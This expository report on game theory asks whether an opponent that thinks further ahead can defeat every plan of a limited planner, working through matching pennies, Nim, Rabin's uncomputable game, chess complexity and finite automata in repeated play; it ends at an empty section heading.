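# Can an adversary that thinks further ahead defeat any plan a limited planner finds?

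## The question and the terms it needs

A player has limited lookahead when it can trace the consequences of its choices only so far. This is true of both human chess players and chess programs, because nobody can follow every continuation of a chess game to its end. Game theorists and computer scientists study such players mostly in contests between two sides, which raises the question of how a limited player fares against an opponent who looks further ahead and reacts to what it does. The intuitive answer is that the limited player will lose, because the opponent will find a flaw in any plan it makes.

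An adversary that thinks further ahead cannot defeat every plan a limited planner finds. Matching pennies and Nim, two games that anyone can solve with pencil and paper, are counterexamples. Some versions of the claim are true under added conditions, and we need a few definitions to distinguish them from the false ones.

### Two forms of the claim

In this report, the agent is the limited planner and the opponent is the adversary that thinks further ahead. The intuitive answer conflates two claims. The weaker claim is that for every plan the agent can find, the opponent has some reaction that defeats it, possibly a different one for each plan. The stronger claim is that the opponent can settle on one strategy first and defeat every such plan with it. The stronger claim implies the weaker, but not the reverse.

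Matching pennies shows the difference between the weaker and stronger forms. Two players each lay down a penny, heads or tails up. The opponent pays the agent 1 if the pennies match, and the agent pays the opponent 1 if they differ. Suppose for now that the agent can only choose a side. The weaker form is then true, because the opponent can defeat heads by playing tails and tails by playing heads. The stronger form is false if both players lay down their pennies at the same time, because an opponent who chose tails beats an agent who chose heads but loses to one who chose tails.

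If the opponent sees the agent's penny before laying its own, the single strategy "lay the other side" beats both choices, so the stronger form is true. In general, an opponent who knows the agent's whole plan in advance can look up the reaction that defeats it, and doing this for every plan is itself a single strategy. An opponent who sees less than the whole plan has to guess the rest.

### What a player can guarantee

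A *plan*, in the strict sense, is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever the opponent does. A *policy*, or strategy, is a rule that gives an action for every situation, so it can respond to the opponent's moves. The two are equivalent in a single round of matching pennies with simultaneous choices, because there is no earlier move to respond to, but they differ sharply in longer games.

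Matching pennies is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, write such a game as a table with a row for each action of the first player and a column for each action of the second. Each cell gives the amount the second player pays the first. If the first player chooses a row and the opponent knows it, she should expect the smallest number in that row. The largest of these row minima is her *pure security level*, the most she can guarantee without using chance. In matching pennies the smallest number in each row is −1, so her pure security level is −1, which is what she gets if she shows her penny before the opponent chooses.

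Suppose instead that the agent tosses a fair coin under a cup and leaves it covered until the opponent has chosen. If the opponent chooses heads, the pennies match half the time, so the agent's average payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. The average is the same if the opponent chooses tails. Even if the opponent knows that the agent is tossing a fair coin and reasons about it for as long as it likes, the agent's average payoff stays at 0, because reasoning can't reveal how the coin landed. The agent can still lose any single round, since the coin toss guarantees only the average.

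A *mixed strategy* chooses at random with stated probabilities, and it need not be a good strategy. If an agent plays heads 60 per cent of the time, the opponent's *best response*, the strategy that earns most against it, is to play tails every time. The agent then averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per round. If the agent plays heads with probability p, a best-responding opponent gains |2p − 1| per round, which is 0 against a fair coin and 1 against a fixed choice. The *exploitability* of the agent's strategy is this gain, measured from what the agent could have secured with the best mixed strategy. It is a worst-case figure, so an opponent who does not know that the agent favours heads may gain nothing.

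John von Neumann proved in 1928 that something like the fair coin exists in every finite two-player zero-sum game. In the notation of Karlin and Peres, let A be the table of payoffs, x the probabilities with which the first player chooses rows, and y those with which the second chooses columns, so that the average payoff is xᵀAy. The minimax theorem is the statement that a single number V satisfies

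max min xᵀAy = V = min max xᵀAy,

where the first player picks x to make the result large and the second picks y to make it small. On the left the first player has to choose her probabilities first and the opponent replies knowing them; on the right the order is reversed. With pure choices the order usually matters, as it does in matching pennies, where it moves the payoff from −1 to +1. With mixed strategies it makes no difference. V is the *value of the game*, the average payoff a player can guarantee with the best mixed strategy, whatever the opponent does.

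This theorem contradicts the intuitive claim. An agent that has an optimal mixed strategy can make a *commitment* to it, binding itself before the other player chooses. It can even publish the probabilities, as long as it hides the outcome of the toss until the opponent has moved. No opponent, however far ahead it thinks, can hold the agent's average payoff below V.

Choosing at random can also help when a game is not symmetrical, as an example from Karlin and Peres shows. Hider puts either one gold coin in his left hand or two in his right, and Chooser picks a hand and keeps what is in it. If she doesn't randomize, she can guarantee nothing, because Hider may have used the other hand. If she picks left with probability 2/3, she averages 2/3 × 1 when Hider uses his left hand and 1/3 × 2 when he uses his right, which is 2/3 either way. Hider can prevent her from averaging more by using his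 left hand with probability 2/3. Randomizing therefore raises the average she can guarantee from 0 to 2/3 without requiring her to look further ahead.

The theorem guarantees the agent only the value of the game, which may be poor. Hider loses 2/3 a round even with perfect play. The theorem also shows that an optimal strategy exists, but not how to find it. The strategy is obvious in matching pennies, but finding it in a game with as many situations as poker takes a vast amount of computation. A limited planner that can't do this computation has to use a strategy whose exploitability is above zero. The agent also needs a real source of randomness, and people who try to randomize in their heads tend to switch sides too often.

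### Three measures of depth

"Looks further" can mean at least three things, and a result proved for one of them need not carry over to the others.

The most familiar measure of how far ahead a player thinks is the number of moves searched, counted in *plies*, where a ply is one move by one player. Since the search usually stops before the game is over, the player also needs an *evaluation function*, which estimates how good each position is where the search stops. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, define lookahead exactly. A player with lookahead k considers the positions k levels further down the game tree and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected evaluation there, assuming she will play as well as possible in between. They point out that she may not carry out the continuation she had in mind, because by her next turn she can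 see deeper into the game and may change her mind. Such a player uses plans to pick her moves but does not follow them to the end, so her opponent faces a policy rather than a fixed plan.

Machine size is a measure of memory. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the opponent's action determines the next state. A machine needs only one state to play heads every time, and two to alternate between heads and tails or to copy the opponent's last action. The measure is most useful when the same game is repeated many times, since a larger machine can keep track of more of what has happened.

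Players can also differ in their level of mutual modelling. In one common scheme, a level-0 player acts without thinking about the other side, a level-1 player plays a best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays a best response to level 1, and so on. Extra levels help only a player who is right about the other's level. Suppose a level-0 agent plays heads out of habit. A level-1 opponent expects heads, plays tails and wins. A level-2 agent would expect tails and play tails, so a level-3 opponent plays heads. If that level-3 opponent faces the level-0 agent, the pennies match and the agent wins.

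A player can be shallow on one measure and deep on another. For example, a program that searches only one ply and looks up the right move in a table of a billion positions does very little search but uses an enormous amount of memory.

### Games in which nothing is hidden

Secrecy protects the agent in matching pennies, but in chess both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. The basic result for games of this kind goes back to a 1913 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In its usual modern form, Zermelo's theorem leaves three possibilities for chess: White has a policy that wins whatever Black does, Black has one that wins whatever White does, or each side has a policy that never loses.

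The textbook proof, for games that must end, works backwards. It starts by marking every final position with its result. It then marks a position as won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position already marked as won for that player, as lost if every move leads to a win for the other side, and as drawn otherwise. This step repeats until the marks reach the starting position. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated Zermelo's original paper and found that he had not argued this way. He mainly wanted to know how many moves a player in a winning position needs to win, and he answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. Dénes König later found a gap in that argument, which László Kalmár closed at the end of the 1920s.

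In Schwalbe and Walker's translation of Zermelo's definition, White can force a win within r moves exactly when there is a non-empty set of continuations with two properties. First, every continuation in the set ends in a win for White within r moves. Second, whenever Black could have departed from one of them with a different legal move, the set contains another continuation that shares all the moves up to that point and then follows the departure. White therefore needs a policy that covers every legal reply by Black, rather than a plan consisting of a single winning line.

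So an agent that plays a winning policy from a won position will win however far ahead its opponent thinks, but in a lost position no amount of lookahead will save it against correct play. Zermelo was clear that he was offering no practical method for playing chess, and he left open which of the three cases chess falls under. This is a serious gap for a limited planner, because a winning policy may exist that it has no hope of finding by search. Sometimes, though, the planner can find such a policy without search.

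### Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, gave a rule for winning. The player writes the heap sizes in binary, one under the other, and counts the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the heaps form what Bouton called a safe combination. The rule is to leave a safe combination after each move whenever possible.

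Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5, with the agent to move. In binary they are 011, 100 and 101. The left column has two 1s, the right column has two, and the middle column has one, from the heap of 3. Cutting that heap from 3 to 1 turns 011 into 001 and makes every column even. No other move does this. The opponent now faces heaps of 1, 4 and 5 and has ten legal moves, and the rule gives the agent an answer to each:

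| Opponent's move | Heaps after it | Agent's answer | Heaps after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the first heap | 0, 4, 5 | cuts the third to 4 | 0, 4, 4 |
| cuts the second to 3 | 1, 3, 5 | cuts the third to 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| cuts the second to 2 | 1, 2, 5 | cuts the third to 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| cuts the second to 1 | 1, 1, 5 | takes the third | 1, 1, 0 |
| takes the second heap | 1, 0, 5 | cuts the third to 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
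| cuts the third to 4 | 1, 4, 4 | takes the first | 0, 4, 4 |
| cuts the third to 3 | 1, 4, 3 | cuts the second to 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| cuts the third to 2 | 1, 4, 2 | cuts the second to 3 | 1, 3, 2 |
| cuts the third to 1 | 1, 4, 1 | takes the second | 1, 0, 1 |
| takes the third heap | 1, 4, 0 | cuts the second to 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Bouton proved that this always works. A move changes exactly one heap, and if the other heaps stay the same, only that heap's original size makes the combination safe. The opponent therefore cannot move from one safe combination to another, but the agent can always restore safety. When the opponent shrinks a heap, the leftmost binary digit that changes must go from 1 to 0. Some other heap has a 1 in that column. The agent changes this 1 to 0 and sets the digits to its right so that every column again has an even number of 1s. The new number is smaller than the old one,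 so the move is legal. The heaps keep shrinking until the table is empty. The empty table is a safe combination, and only the agent can move to one, so the agent takes the last counter.

The opponent in this argument may search to the end of the game, use a computer of any size and know Bouton's rule, but it still loses to an agent that examines no continuations and only checks whether columns are even. The claim that a deeper opponent can defeat any plan a limited planner finds is therefore false without further conditions, even in a game where the opponent can see the whole position.

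It matters that the agent has a policy rather than a plan with every move written down before the game. A plan would have to begin by cutting the heap of 3 to 1, since any other start lets the opponent leave a safe combination. If the opponent then takes the first heap, the agent can keep the win only by cutting the third heap. But if the opponent cuts the third heap to 4, the agent can keep the win only by taking the first heap. No single second move works in both cases, so for every plan, the opponent has a reaction that defeats it, and the weaker form of the claim is true of plans in this game.

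The stronger form is false even for plans. Against any opponent strategy that does not involve chance, Bouton's rule produces one definite sequence of moves. That sequence, written down beforehand, is a plan that beats that opponent. An opponent that randomizes its moves cannot be certain of defeating every plan either, because it would have to know the agent's plan before the game.

### Four questions to put to any contest

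The outcome of a contest between a limited agent and an opponent that thinks further ahead depends on whether the game is winnable for the agent, what the opponent observes, whether the agent can revise its choice, and whether the agent's behaviour is predictable.

The first question is whether the agent can win at all from its starting position. If it has to move first from heaps of 1, 4 and 5, it faces a safe combination, and an opponent that plays correctly will beat it however far ahead the agent looks. Such starts are rare in Nim. Bouton lists 35 safe combinations with three heaps of at most fifteen counters, which by his formula is about 5 per cent of the possible combinations. A loss from one of them is not evidence about the limits of the agent's planning. If the outcome is an amount rather than a win or a loss, the corresponding question is how high the value of the game is.

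The opponent's observations include what it can infer. Karlin and Peres describe a game in which a fair coin decides between two tables of payoffs. Only the first player sees the result, but she has to move openly before the second player does. If she picks the better row in whichever table applies, her move reveals the result, and an opponent who notices holds her to an average of 1.5. If she ignores the result, she averages 2.5. Karlin and Peres compare her position to that of the Allies in the Second World War, who had broken the German Enigma code but could not act freely on what they read without revealing that they had broken it.

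Unlike the agent with a list of moves, the agent with Bouton's rule can revise its moves. Revision can also reverse an advantage. If the agent in matching pennies may turn its coin over after seeing the opponent's, it wins every round, however far ahead the opponent thinks.

Being predictable hurts an agent in some games but not in others. In Nim, an opponent who knows Bouton's rule can predict every move of an agent that follows it, but gains nothing by doing so if the game starts from an unsafe position. In matching pennies, an agent loses 1 every round if the opponent can predict which side it will play, whether the opponent saw the coin, spotted a habit or worked out how the agent thinks.

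## Rabin's game: a winning strategy that no program can carry out

A winning policy that exists by Zermelo's theorem may be much harder to follow than Bouton's rule for Nim. The logician Michael Rabin published an extreme case in *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957). His game has three moves, no chance and no hidden information, and one player has a winning policy that no computer program can carry out. Velupillai's *The Computable Approach to Economics* quotes Rabin as saying that "the player who in theory can always win cannot do so in practice".

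The limited agent is the second player. It must use a program that always eventually produces a move. The program can be arbitrarily long and slow, so there is no cap on the number of plies it looks ahead or on machine size.

### The rules, with squares

Suppes (1958) set out the rules in a review of Rabin's paper. Both players know a function g that a program can compute, and all numbers in the game are natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …). Player I picks a number i. Player II sees i and picks a number j. Player I sees j and picks a number k. Player I wins if g(k) = i + j, and otherwise player II wins. Player II therefore wants i + j to be missing from the list g(0), g(1), g(2), …, and player I wants to find where it appears.

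Suppose g(k) = k², so the list is 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Player II can add 0 if i is not a square and 2 if it is. Two squares never differ by 2, so the sum is never a square, and player II always wins, however long player I thinks. For example, if player I opens with 9, player II adds 2 to make 11, which is not a square.

This works because a program can tell whether a number is a square. Rabin needed a list whose gaps no program can reliably find.

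### Simple sets

A set of numbers is *listable* if some program, left running for ever, prints exactly its members. The squares are listable, and a program can also recognise the numbers that are not squares. For some other listable sets, no program can recognise all the numbers outside the set. Every member will eventually be printed, but a number that has not been printed yet may still be printed later, however long the program has run.

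In 1944, the logician Emil Post proved that *simple sets* exist. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable Problems*, defines a simple set S as a listable set with infinitely many numbers outside it, but no program can list an infinite set of those numbers. A program may list a few numbers outside S, but it can't keep listing new ones forever without including one that is in S.

We can build such a set S by numbering all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and running them side by side, giving each a few more steps in turn. The first time program e prints a number greater than 2e, we put that number into S and ignore program e from then on. Any program that prints infinitely many different numbers must eventually print one greater than 2e, so S contains at least one of its numbers. S also leaves out infinitely many numbers. Only programs 0 to n − 1 can contribute a number no greater than 2n, so S contains at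 most n of the 2n + 1 numbers from 0 to 2n.

For Rabin's game, let g(k) be the number in position k of the printout of S. Computing g(k) only requires running the listing program until it reaches position k.

### Why player II can win, and why no program can do it

Player II has a winning policy because infinitely many numbers lie outside S. For any i, some number t greater than i lies outside S. Player II picks j = t − i, which makes the sum t, and no k satisfies g(k) = t.

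Now suppose that a program could carry out a winning policy, and write f(i) for its reply to i. Poonen and Suppes both give the short argument that this is impossible:

1. Another program could compute i + f(i) for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and print the results.
2. The printout would contain infinitely many different numbers, since i + f(i) is at least i.
3. Every number in it would lie outside S, because f always wins.
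4. The program would then be listing an infinite set outside S, which contradicts the definition of a simple set.

A program playing as player II can still win some games. For example, the program "always pick 0" wins whenever player I opens with a number outside S. But every program loses to infinitely many openings, so correcting its replies one at a time never produces a program that always wins. If a program lost to only finitely many openings, a programmer could add a table of the right replies to those, and the repaired program would always win, which the proof rules out.

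### How player I finds the flaw

Suppose player I has a copy of player II's program. Player I can go through all pairs of numbers i and k, starting with small ones, until it finds a pair where g(k) = i + f(i). Such a pair must exist, because otherwise f would be a winning policy, which no program can carry out. Player I then opens with that i, receives the reply it has already computed, and answers with k. Against a bad rule in the game with squares, such as "always add 3", the search soon reaches i = 1 and k = 2, since 1 + 3 = 2².

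The opponent is also an ordinary program. It has no access to the uncomputable policy and looks no further ahead in the three-move game than player II does. It wins because player II's rule is fixed and the opponent can examine it before making the first move.

Player I loses this advantage if it has to open without knowing anything about the rule. For any opening, some j makes the sum fall outside S, and a program that always answers with that j beats that opening. Every program still loses to some opening, but no single strategy defeats every program, so only the weaker form of the claim holds here.

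Suppes reports that Rabin also showed that if the players repeat the game and player II always uses the same computable strategy, player I can discover a way to win after finitely many plays. One method is to open with 0, 1, 2 and so on, record each reply, and keep running the listing of S. Eventually the sum of one of these openings and its reply appears in the listing, at position k. Player I repeats that opening, gets the same reply, and plays k. Player I doesn't need to reconstruct the program, but can't know in advance how many plays this will take. The method also depends on player II keeping the same strategy, because if player II changes its reply to an opening it has lost to, player I has to start looking again.

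### What a coin does for player II

A more natural example of a simple set turned up later. Nakayama's *Undecidability and Randomness in Games*, a survey in Japanese, describes the connection that Andrei Kolmogorov made in 1963 between simple sets and randomness. A number is random in this sense if no program much shorter than its binary digits prints it. A number whose 200 million binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 is not random, because a very short program prints it. The numbers that are not random form a simple set. When Rabin's game uses this set, player II wins if the sum is random, and player I wins otherwise.

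No program can always win for player II, because it would give short descriptions of numbers that have none. This also gives player I an easy opening. Suppose that player II's program is a million bits long and player I opens with 2 to the power of 2,000,000. The sum of the two players' numbers has at least two million binary digits, but player II's program and the exponent together describe it in little more than a million bits, so it is not random. Player I needs to know only roughly how long the program is, although finding the right k could take longer than any real computer would last.

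The theorem covers programs without a source of chance, and in this version of the game a coin changes the result almost completely. Here a number is "random" if no program at least 11 bits shorter than the number prints it. Player II looks at i, chooses a length of n binary digits, longer than i, and tosses a coin for each digit of the sum after the first, which must be 1. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ numbers of that length, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are short enough to make one of them non-random, so the sum fails to be random with probability below 1/512. Knowing the procedure doesn't help player I, who must choose i before the toss. How much the coin helps depends on the set. With the set built from the numbered programs above, a similar draw guarantees player II only about half the games, and some other simple sets leave out a smaller share of numbers.

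### Polynomials instead of programs

J. P. Jones showed in 1982 that the rules don't need to mention programs. In his games, the players take turns choosing natural numbers for the variables of a polynomial with integer coefficients. The player who moves last wins if the result is zero; otherwise the other player wins. The game with squares is one of these games, with the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − x₃².

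Nakayama explains how Jones adapted Rabin's theorem to polynomial games. For any listable set, there is a polynomial that gives a four-move game for each n, which the first player can win exactly when n is in the set. Adding Rabin's first two moves at the start, with n as their sum, produces a six-move polynomial game in which neither player has a computable winning strategy.

Jones described a family of games with only four moves for which no algorithm can always determine which player has a winning strategy. He also showed that, for any sound theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list, there is a four-move game in which the theory proves that one of the players has a winning strategy but cannot prove which. An agent that loses such a game may be unable to tell whether it lost because it played badly or because its opponent had a winning strategy from the start.

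Winning strategies in other games can be even harder to obtain than the one in Rabin's game. There, player II would need only an oracle for the halting problem, a device that reports whether any given program ever stops, which it could use to check whether the listing of S ever reaches a given number. Blass (1972), in *Complexity of winning strategies*, studied games with computable rules and no fixed limit on the number of moves. In some of them, that oracle isn't enough for a winning strategy, nor is an oracle that reports whether programs using the first oracle ever stop, nor any oracle built by repeating this step a finite number of times.

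Nakayama concedes that these games do not model the decisions economists usually study, but adds that uncomputable best responses also occur in the infinitely repeated games that are standard in economics.

### Chess on larger boards

Rabin's game needs infinitely many possible moves. In a finite game, a program with enough time and memory can always find the right policy by marking positions backwards from the end, so the question becomes how much time it needs. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. Jones (1991) proved in *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games* that even a polynomial game of four moves may have no winning strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time.

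Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n\*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, proved the best-known result of this type for a familiar game. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can correctly decide, for every position on every n by n board, whether White can force a win. Their version of chess omits the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move.

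This theorem applies to a player who searches a fixed number of plies. The number of legal moves on an n-by-n board is at most a small multiple of n³, so a search of, say, six plies takes polynomial time if the evaluation function also runs in polynomial time. On large enough boards, such a player must misjudge who is winning in some positions. The same is true of every other method that judges positions in polynomial time.

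It doesn't follow so directly that a player with limited time per move must play badly. Suppose a program played perfectly and needed only polynomial time for each move. Letting it play both sides would reveal who wins, but this could be slow, because without the fifty-move rule the game might last for an exponential number of moves. In his own work on games, Fraenkel tolerates a strategy that leads to very long play, but not one that takes too long to compute. The program would still make it possible to decide who wins with a modest amount of memory, by following Black's replies one at a time. Most complexity theorists believe that deciding this with so little memory is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

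The theorem also does not apply directly to chess on the ordinary 64-square board. That game has finitely many positions, so a large enough table would immediately give the right move in each, although nobody could build it. The theorem also does not show that hard positions are common. It concerns arbitrary positions rather than games from a fixed start, as Manurung points out in *Computational Intractability of Fischer Random Chess*. In a later article, Fraenkel warned against inferring difficulty from the number of moves alone, since a moderately large game of Nim has more moves than chess but an easy winning strategy.

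The same theorem applies to an opponent that has more time than the agent but still only polynomial time, so the opponent must misjudge some positions too. In Rabin's game, player I can search for a flaw in a known program and be certain that the search will end in a win. On a large chessboard, by contrast, the agent's errors help the opponent only if the opponent can steer the game towards them and recognise them.

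## Matching pennies between a small machine and a larger one

Rabin's player II may use a program of any length, but loses to an opponent who can read the program before moving. An opponent without that access has to infer the agent's rule from its play, which takes memory. Game theorists have nearly worked out how much more memory the opponent needs than the agent for finite automata that play matching pennies forever.

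The stakes are the same as before, and the opponent again wins a round when the pennies differ. The agent's machine has k states and the opponent's has m, where m is larger than k. Each player chooses a machine before the first round without seeing the other's choice. The choice may be random, but the machines are deterministic. Because there are only k × m pairs of states, some pair must recur, and from then on the play repeats in a cycle. The payoff is the agent's average per round over this cycle, so wins and losses before the cycle starts don't count.

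Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, notes that the number of states measures how complicated a rule is, not how hard it is to find. The model fits a clever programmer who has to put a strategy into a small device. The number of states also differs from recall, which is the number of past rounds a player can look back on. A player with limited recall knows only the most recent rounds, while an automaton can remember one old fact and forget everything since.

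### Predicting a two-state machine

Suppose the agent uses the two-state machine that starts with heads and then copies the opponent's last action. The opponent knows only that the agent has at most two states. It records what the agent does after each combination of pennies, and if it has no record for a combination, it guesses that the agent will repeat its last action. In the first round, it guesses heads. It always plays the opposite of the action it expects from the agent.

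| Round | Opponent expects | Opponent lays | Agent lays | Winner | What the opponent notes about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | heads | opponent | nothing yet |
| 2 | heads | tails | tails | agent | after its heads met tails, it lays tails |
| 3 | tails | heads | tails | opponent | after its tails met tails, it lays tails |
| 4 | tails | heads | heads | agent | after its tails met heads, it lays heads |
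| 5 | heads | tails | heads | opponent | after its heads met heads, it lays heads |
| 6 | tails | heads | tails | opponent | nothing new |

The opponent wins every round from the fifth onwards. The method works against any two-state machine. If the two states prescribe different actions, the agent's penny shows which state the machine is in, and four notes describe the machine completely. If they prescribe the same action, the agent always plays it. The opponent can guess wrong only in the first round and once for each note, so it loses at most five rounds.

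A larger agent is harder to predict because it can play heads in several states, so seeing the penny no longer reveals which state it is in. A machine with 20 states can play any sequence of 20 heads and tails before it has to repeat itself, and there are 2²⁰ such sequences, slightly more than a million.

### A polynomial advantage

Ben-Porath's main theorem, in the published version of the same paper (1993), is that a polynomial advantage in size gives the larger machine no benefit in the limit. If m is any fixed power of k, such as k² or k¹⁰, the value of the game approaches 0 as k grows, as if the machines were equally large. The same holds whenever the logarithm of m becomes negligible compared with k.

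Neyman gives a short proof in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Before the game, the agent tosses a fair coin k times and builds a machine that repeats the resulting sequence whatever the opponent does. The opponent's machine begins each pass through the sequence in one of its m states, and that state and the sequence determine all its moves during the pass. From any given starting state, its moves amount to guesses at k coin tosses, so its chance of winning many more than half of them shrinks exponentially with k. The chance that it does this well from at least one of its m states is at most m times as large, and this chance goes to zero as k grows unless m also grows exponentially. The opponent sees the sequence repeatedly, but its machine can't store enough of it to benefit.

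If the agent has a thousand states and the opponent a million, Azuma's inequality, which Neyman uses to bound runs of luck, implies that the chance of the opponent winning 0.2 or more per round from at least one of its million starting states is at most about 1 in 500. The theorem is about large machines, and for an agent with 20 states and an opponent with 400, the same calculation rules out only gains above roughly 0.8 per round, which is almost no protection.

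### Why the threshold is exponential

Neyman also proved that an exponential advantage is enough to defeat the agent. If m grows at least as fast as bᵏ for some base b greater than 2, such as 2.001ᵏ, the agent's average payoff approaches −1, its pure security level.

The opponent's machine contains a long list of random sequences, each k actions long. It uses the first sequence as a prediction of the agent's next k actions and plays the opposite of each. As long as the predictions are right, the opponent's penny is always the opposite of the agent's, so the agent's next state depends only on its current one. After k such rounds, an agent with k states must be back in a state it has already visited, and it will repeat the same loop for as long as it keeps losing. The opponent's machine also contains a random guess about where in the sequence the loop begins. If that guess is right too, the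 opponent wins every round from then on. If a prediction fails, the machine moves on to the next sequence.

Each sequence is right with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the guess about the loop is right with probability at least 1/k. For k = 20, one attempt in about 21 million succeeds. A list five times as long, with 105 million sequences, fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Each sequence takes up 20 states, so the whole machine has about 2.1 billion states.

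Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found that the opponent needs fewer states if it tolerates a few wrong predictions. Far more sequences are nearly right than exactly right, so a shorter list is enough. When the opponent has about 1.999ᵏ states, the agent's average payoff is still above −1 but very close to it, so the payoff doesn't drop suddenly at 2ᵏ. They also showed that in general the threshold is mᵏ, where m is the number of actions available to the player with fewer.

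The exponential comes partly from counting states instead of bits. A machine with m states can store log₂ m bits, while an agent with k states can repeat a loop of k unpredictable heads and tails, which is k bits. The opponent therefore needs roughly 2ᵏ states to store the whole loop. Against an agent with 20 states, that is about a million states, or 20 bits of memory, which is less than three bytes. An opponent with an ordinary computer easily has enough memory for this, but not for the loop of an agent with a trillion states.

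The case in which m is about 2 to the power θk, for some θ between 0 and 1, falls between the two theorems. The opponent can then store only a fraction θ of the loop. Neyman and Spencer use an earlier result of Neyman's to bound what it can do with this much information. In matching pennies with θ = ½, the bound is 89 per cent correct predictions for large k, at which the agent would lose 0.78 per round. With θ = ¾ it is 96 per cent. In 2008 they still listed how well the opponent can actually predict in this range as an open problem. Neyman had conjectured that the agent's average converges for every θ, with at most one exception where it may jump, and their theorem rules out a jump at θ = 1.

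### One machine that beats them all

Neyman's opponent chooses its list at random, so it beats each machine the agent might use with high probability, but any particular list may fail against some of them. The stronger form of the claim requires one fixed machine that beats every machine with k states. Such a machine exists here, whereas in Rabin's game no single strategy defeats every program.

Ben-Porath's working paper describes how to build the larger machine, the agent's opponent. The designer lists every k-state machine the agent could use. The opponent starts by playing the moves that would beat the first machine on the list. When a prediction fails, it switches to a machine that fits the play so far. The designer can work out how each listed machine would have responded to that play, so the opponent can be built to predict from the state that machine would now be in. The drawback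 is that the list contains k²ᵏ⁺¹ × 2ᵏ machines, or about 2 × 10⁵⁹ for k = 20.

*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) reduced this to 2ᵏ multiplied by a polynomial in k, where "beats" means winning all but finitely many rounds. Once the opponent is winning, it needs to know only the sequence of actions the agent produces while losing, not what the agent would do after a win. An agent with exactly k states can produce at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ × k such sequences, or about 42 million for k = 20.

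This saving creates a problem. Because the patterns leave out how the agent reacts when it wins, the opponent loses track of the agent's state after a wrong prediction. Makarov therefore includes many copies of each pattern in random order. He proves that a random arrangement has a positive probability of beating every k-state machine, so at least one arrangement beats them all, but the proof doesn't identify it.

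He also proves that such a machine can't be much smaller than 2ᵏ. While it keeps losing, an agent with 20 states can repeat any one of 52,377 different loops of 20 actions, not counting loops that are a shorter loop repeated. To beat them all, the opponent's machine needs a cycle of at least 20 states for each loop, and no two cycles can share a state because each state has only one successor after a win. The machine therefore needs at least 1,047,540 states.

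The table gives the number of states the opponent needs against a 20-state agent, based on the estimates in the proofs. The constructions are not economical, so most of these figures are upper limits.

| Opponent's situation | States |
|---|---|
| Knows the agent's machine and its starting state | 20 are enough |
| Knows the machine but not its starting state | 400 are enough |
| Knows only the number of states, and draws a list by lot | 2.1 billion are enough more than 99 per cent of the time |
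| Knows only the number of states, and uses one fixed machine | at least 1,047,540 |
| The same, by Makarov's construction | about 18 trillion are enough |
| The same, by Ben-Porath's construction | about 4.6 × 10⁶⁰ are enough |

Knowing the agent's machine therefore helps the opponent far more than having additional states. Hiding only the starting state may not protect the agent at all. Makarov's computations for machines with one to four states suggest that the opponent still needs no more states than the agent, but he cannot explain this and warns that the evidence is limited.

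Drawing a machine at random protected the agent against an opponent with a polynomial advantage, but it doesn't help against Makarov's machine, which beats every machine the agent could draw.

### Learning the agent's rule

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, removed the cap on the opponent's memory and found a strategy for matching pennies that eventually wins every round against any finite automaton. The number of rounds before this happens and the strategy's computing time are both polynomial in the number of the automaton's states. The opponent doesn't have to know this number, because it can start by assuming the automaton has two states and double its estimate whenever the play contradicts it.

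The opponent's main difficulty is that it can't see which state the agent is in, so it plays a fixed test sequence and uses the agent's responses as a label for that state. For each label, the opponent keeps a list of moves that have won after that response. When the label comes up again, the opponent replays the list, tries one more move, and adds whichever move would have won to the end. If a list that used to win now loses, two different states must have produced the same label. The opponent then adds that list to the test, which tells the two states apart, and starts its lists afresh. An agent with 20 states has 190 pairs of states, so this happens at most 190 times. Once a list has won 460 rounds in a row, the agent must be in a loop, and the opponent can identify the loop and keep repeating the moves that beat it.

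The guarantee is weak for small machines. With 20 states, the worst case is tens of billions of rounds, about the same as for Neyman's guessing machine. But doubling the number of states to 40 multiplies the learner's worst case by a few hundred, and the guessing machine's by about eight million. The learner is consistent with the exponential threshold because its notes take up a polynomial number of bits, and a machine that can hold that many bits has exponentially many states.

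Polynomial learning depends on the agent being unable to punish the opponent for earlier experiments. The agent can punish such experiments in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas in matching pennies the opponent can win any round in which it predicts the agent's move.

Fortnow and Whang also considered agents that can run any polynomial-time program, with no fixed limit on memory. An opponent with a single computable strategy can eventually win every round against any such agent. The opponent goes through a list of all polynomial-time programs, assuming that the agent is using the first and moving to the next whenever it loses a round. Because the agent's program is on the list, the opponent eventually stops losing, but it may first lose one round for each program listed before the agent's.

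This opponent can't run in polynomial time. If it did, an agent could simulate it to predict its next move and match it every time, still in polynomial time. By the same argument, no deterministic computable strategy beats every computable agent. An opponent with enough computation can beat every agent in a class, but some agent outside that class will always beat it.

### Machines that can toss a coin

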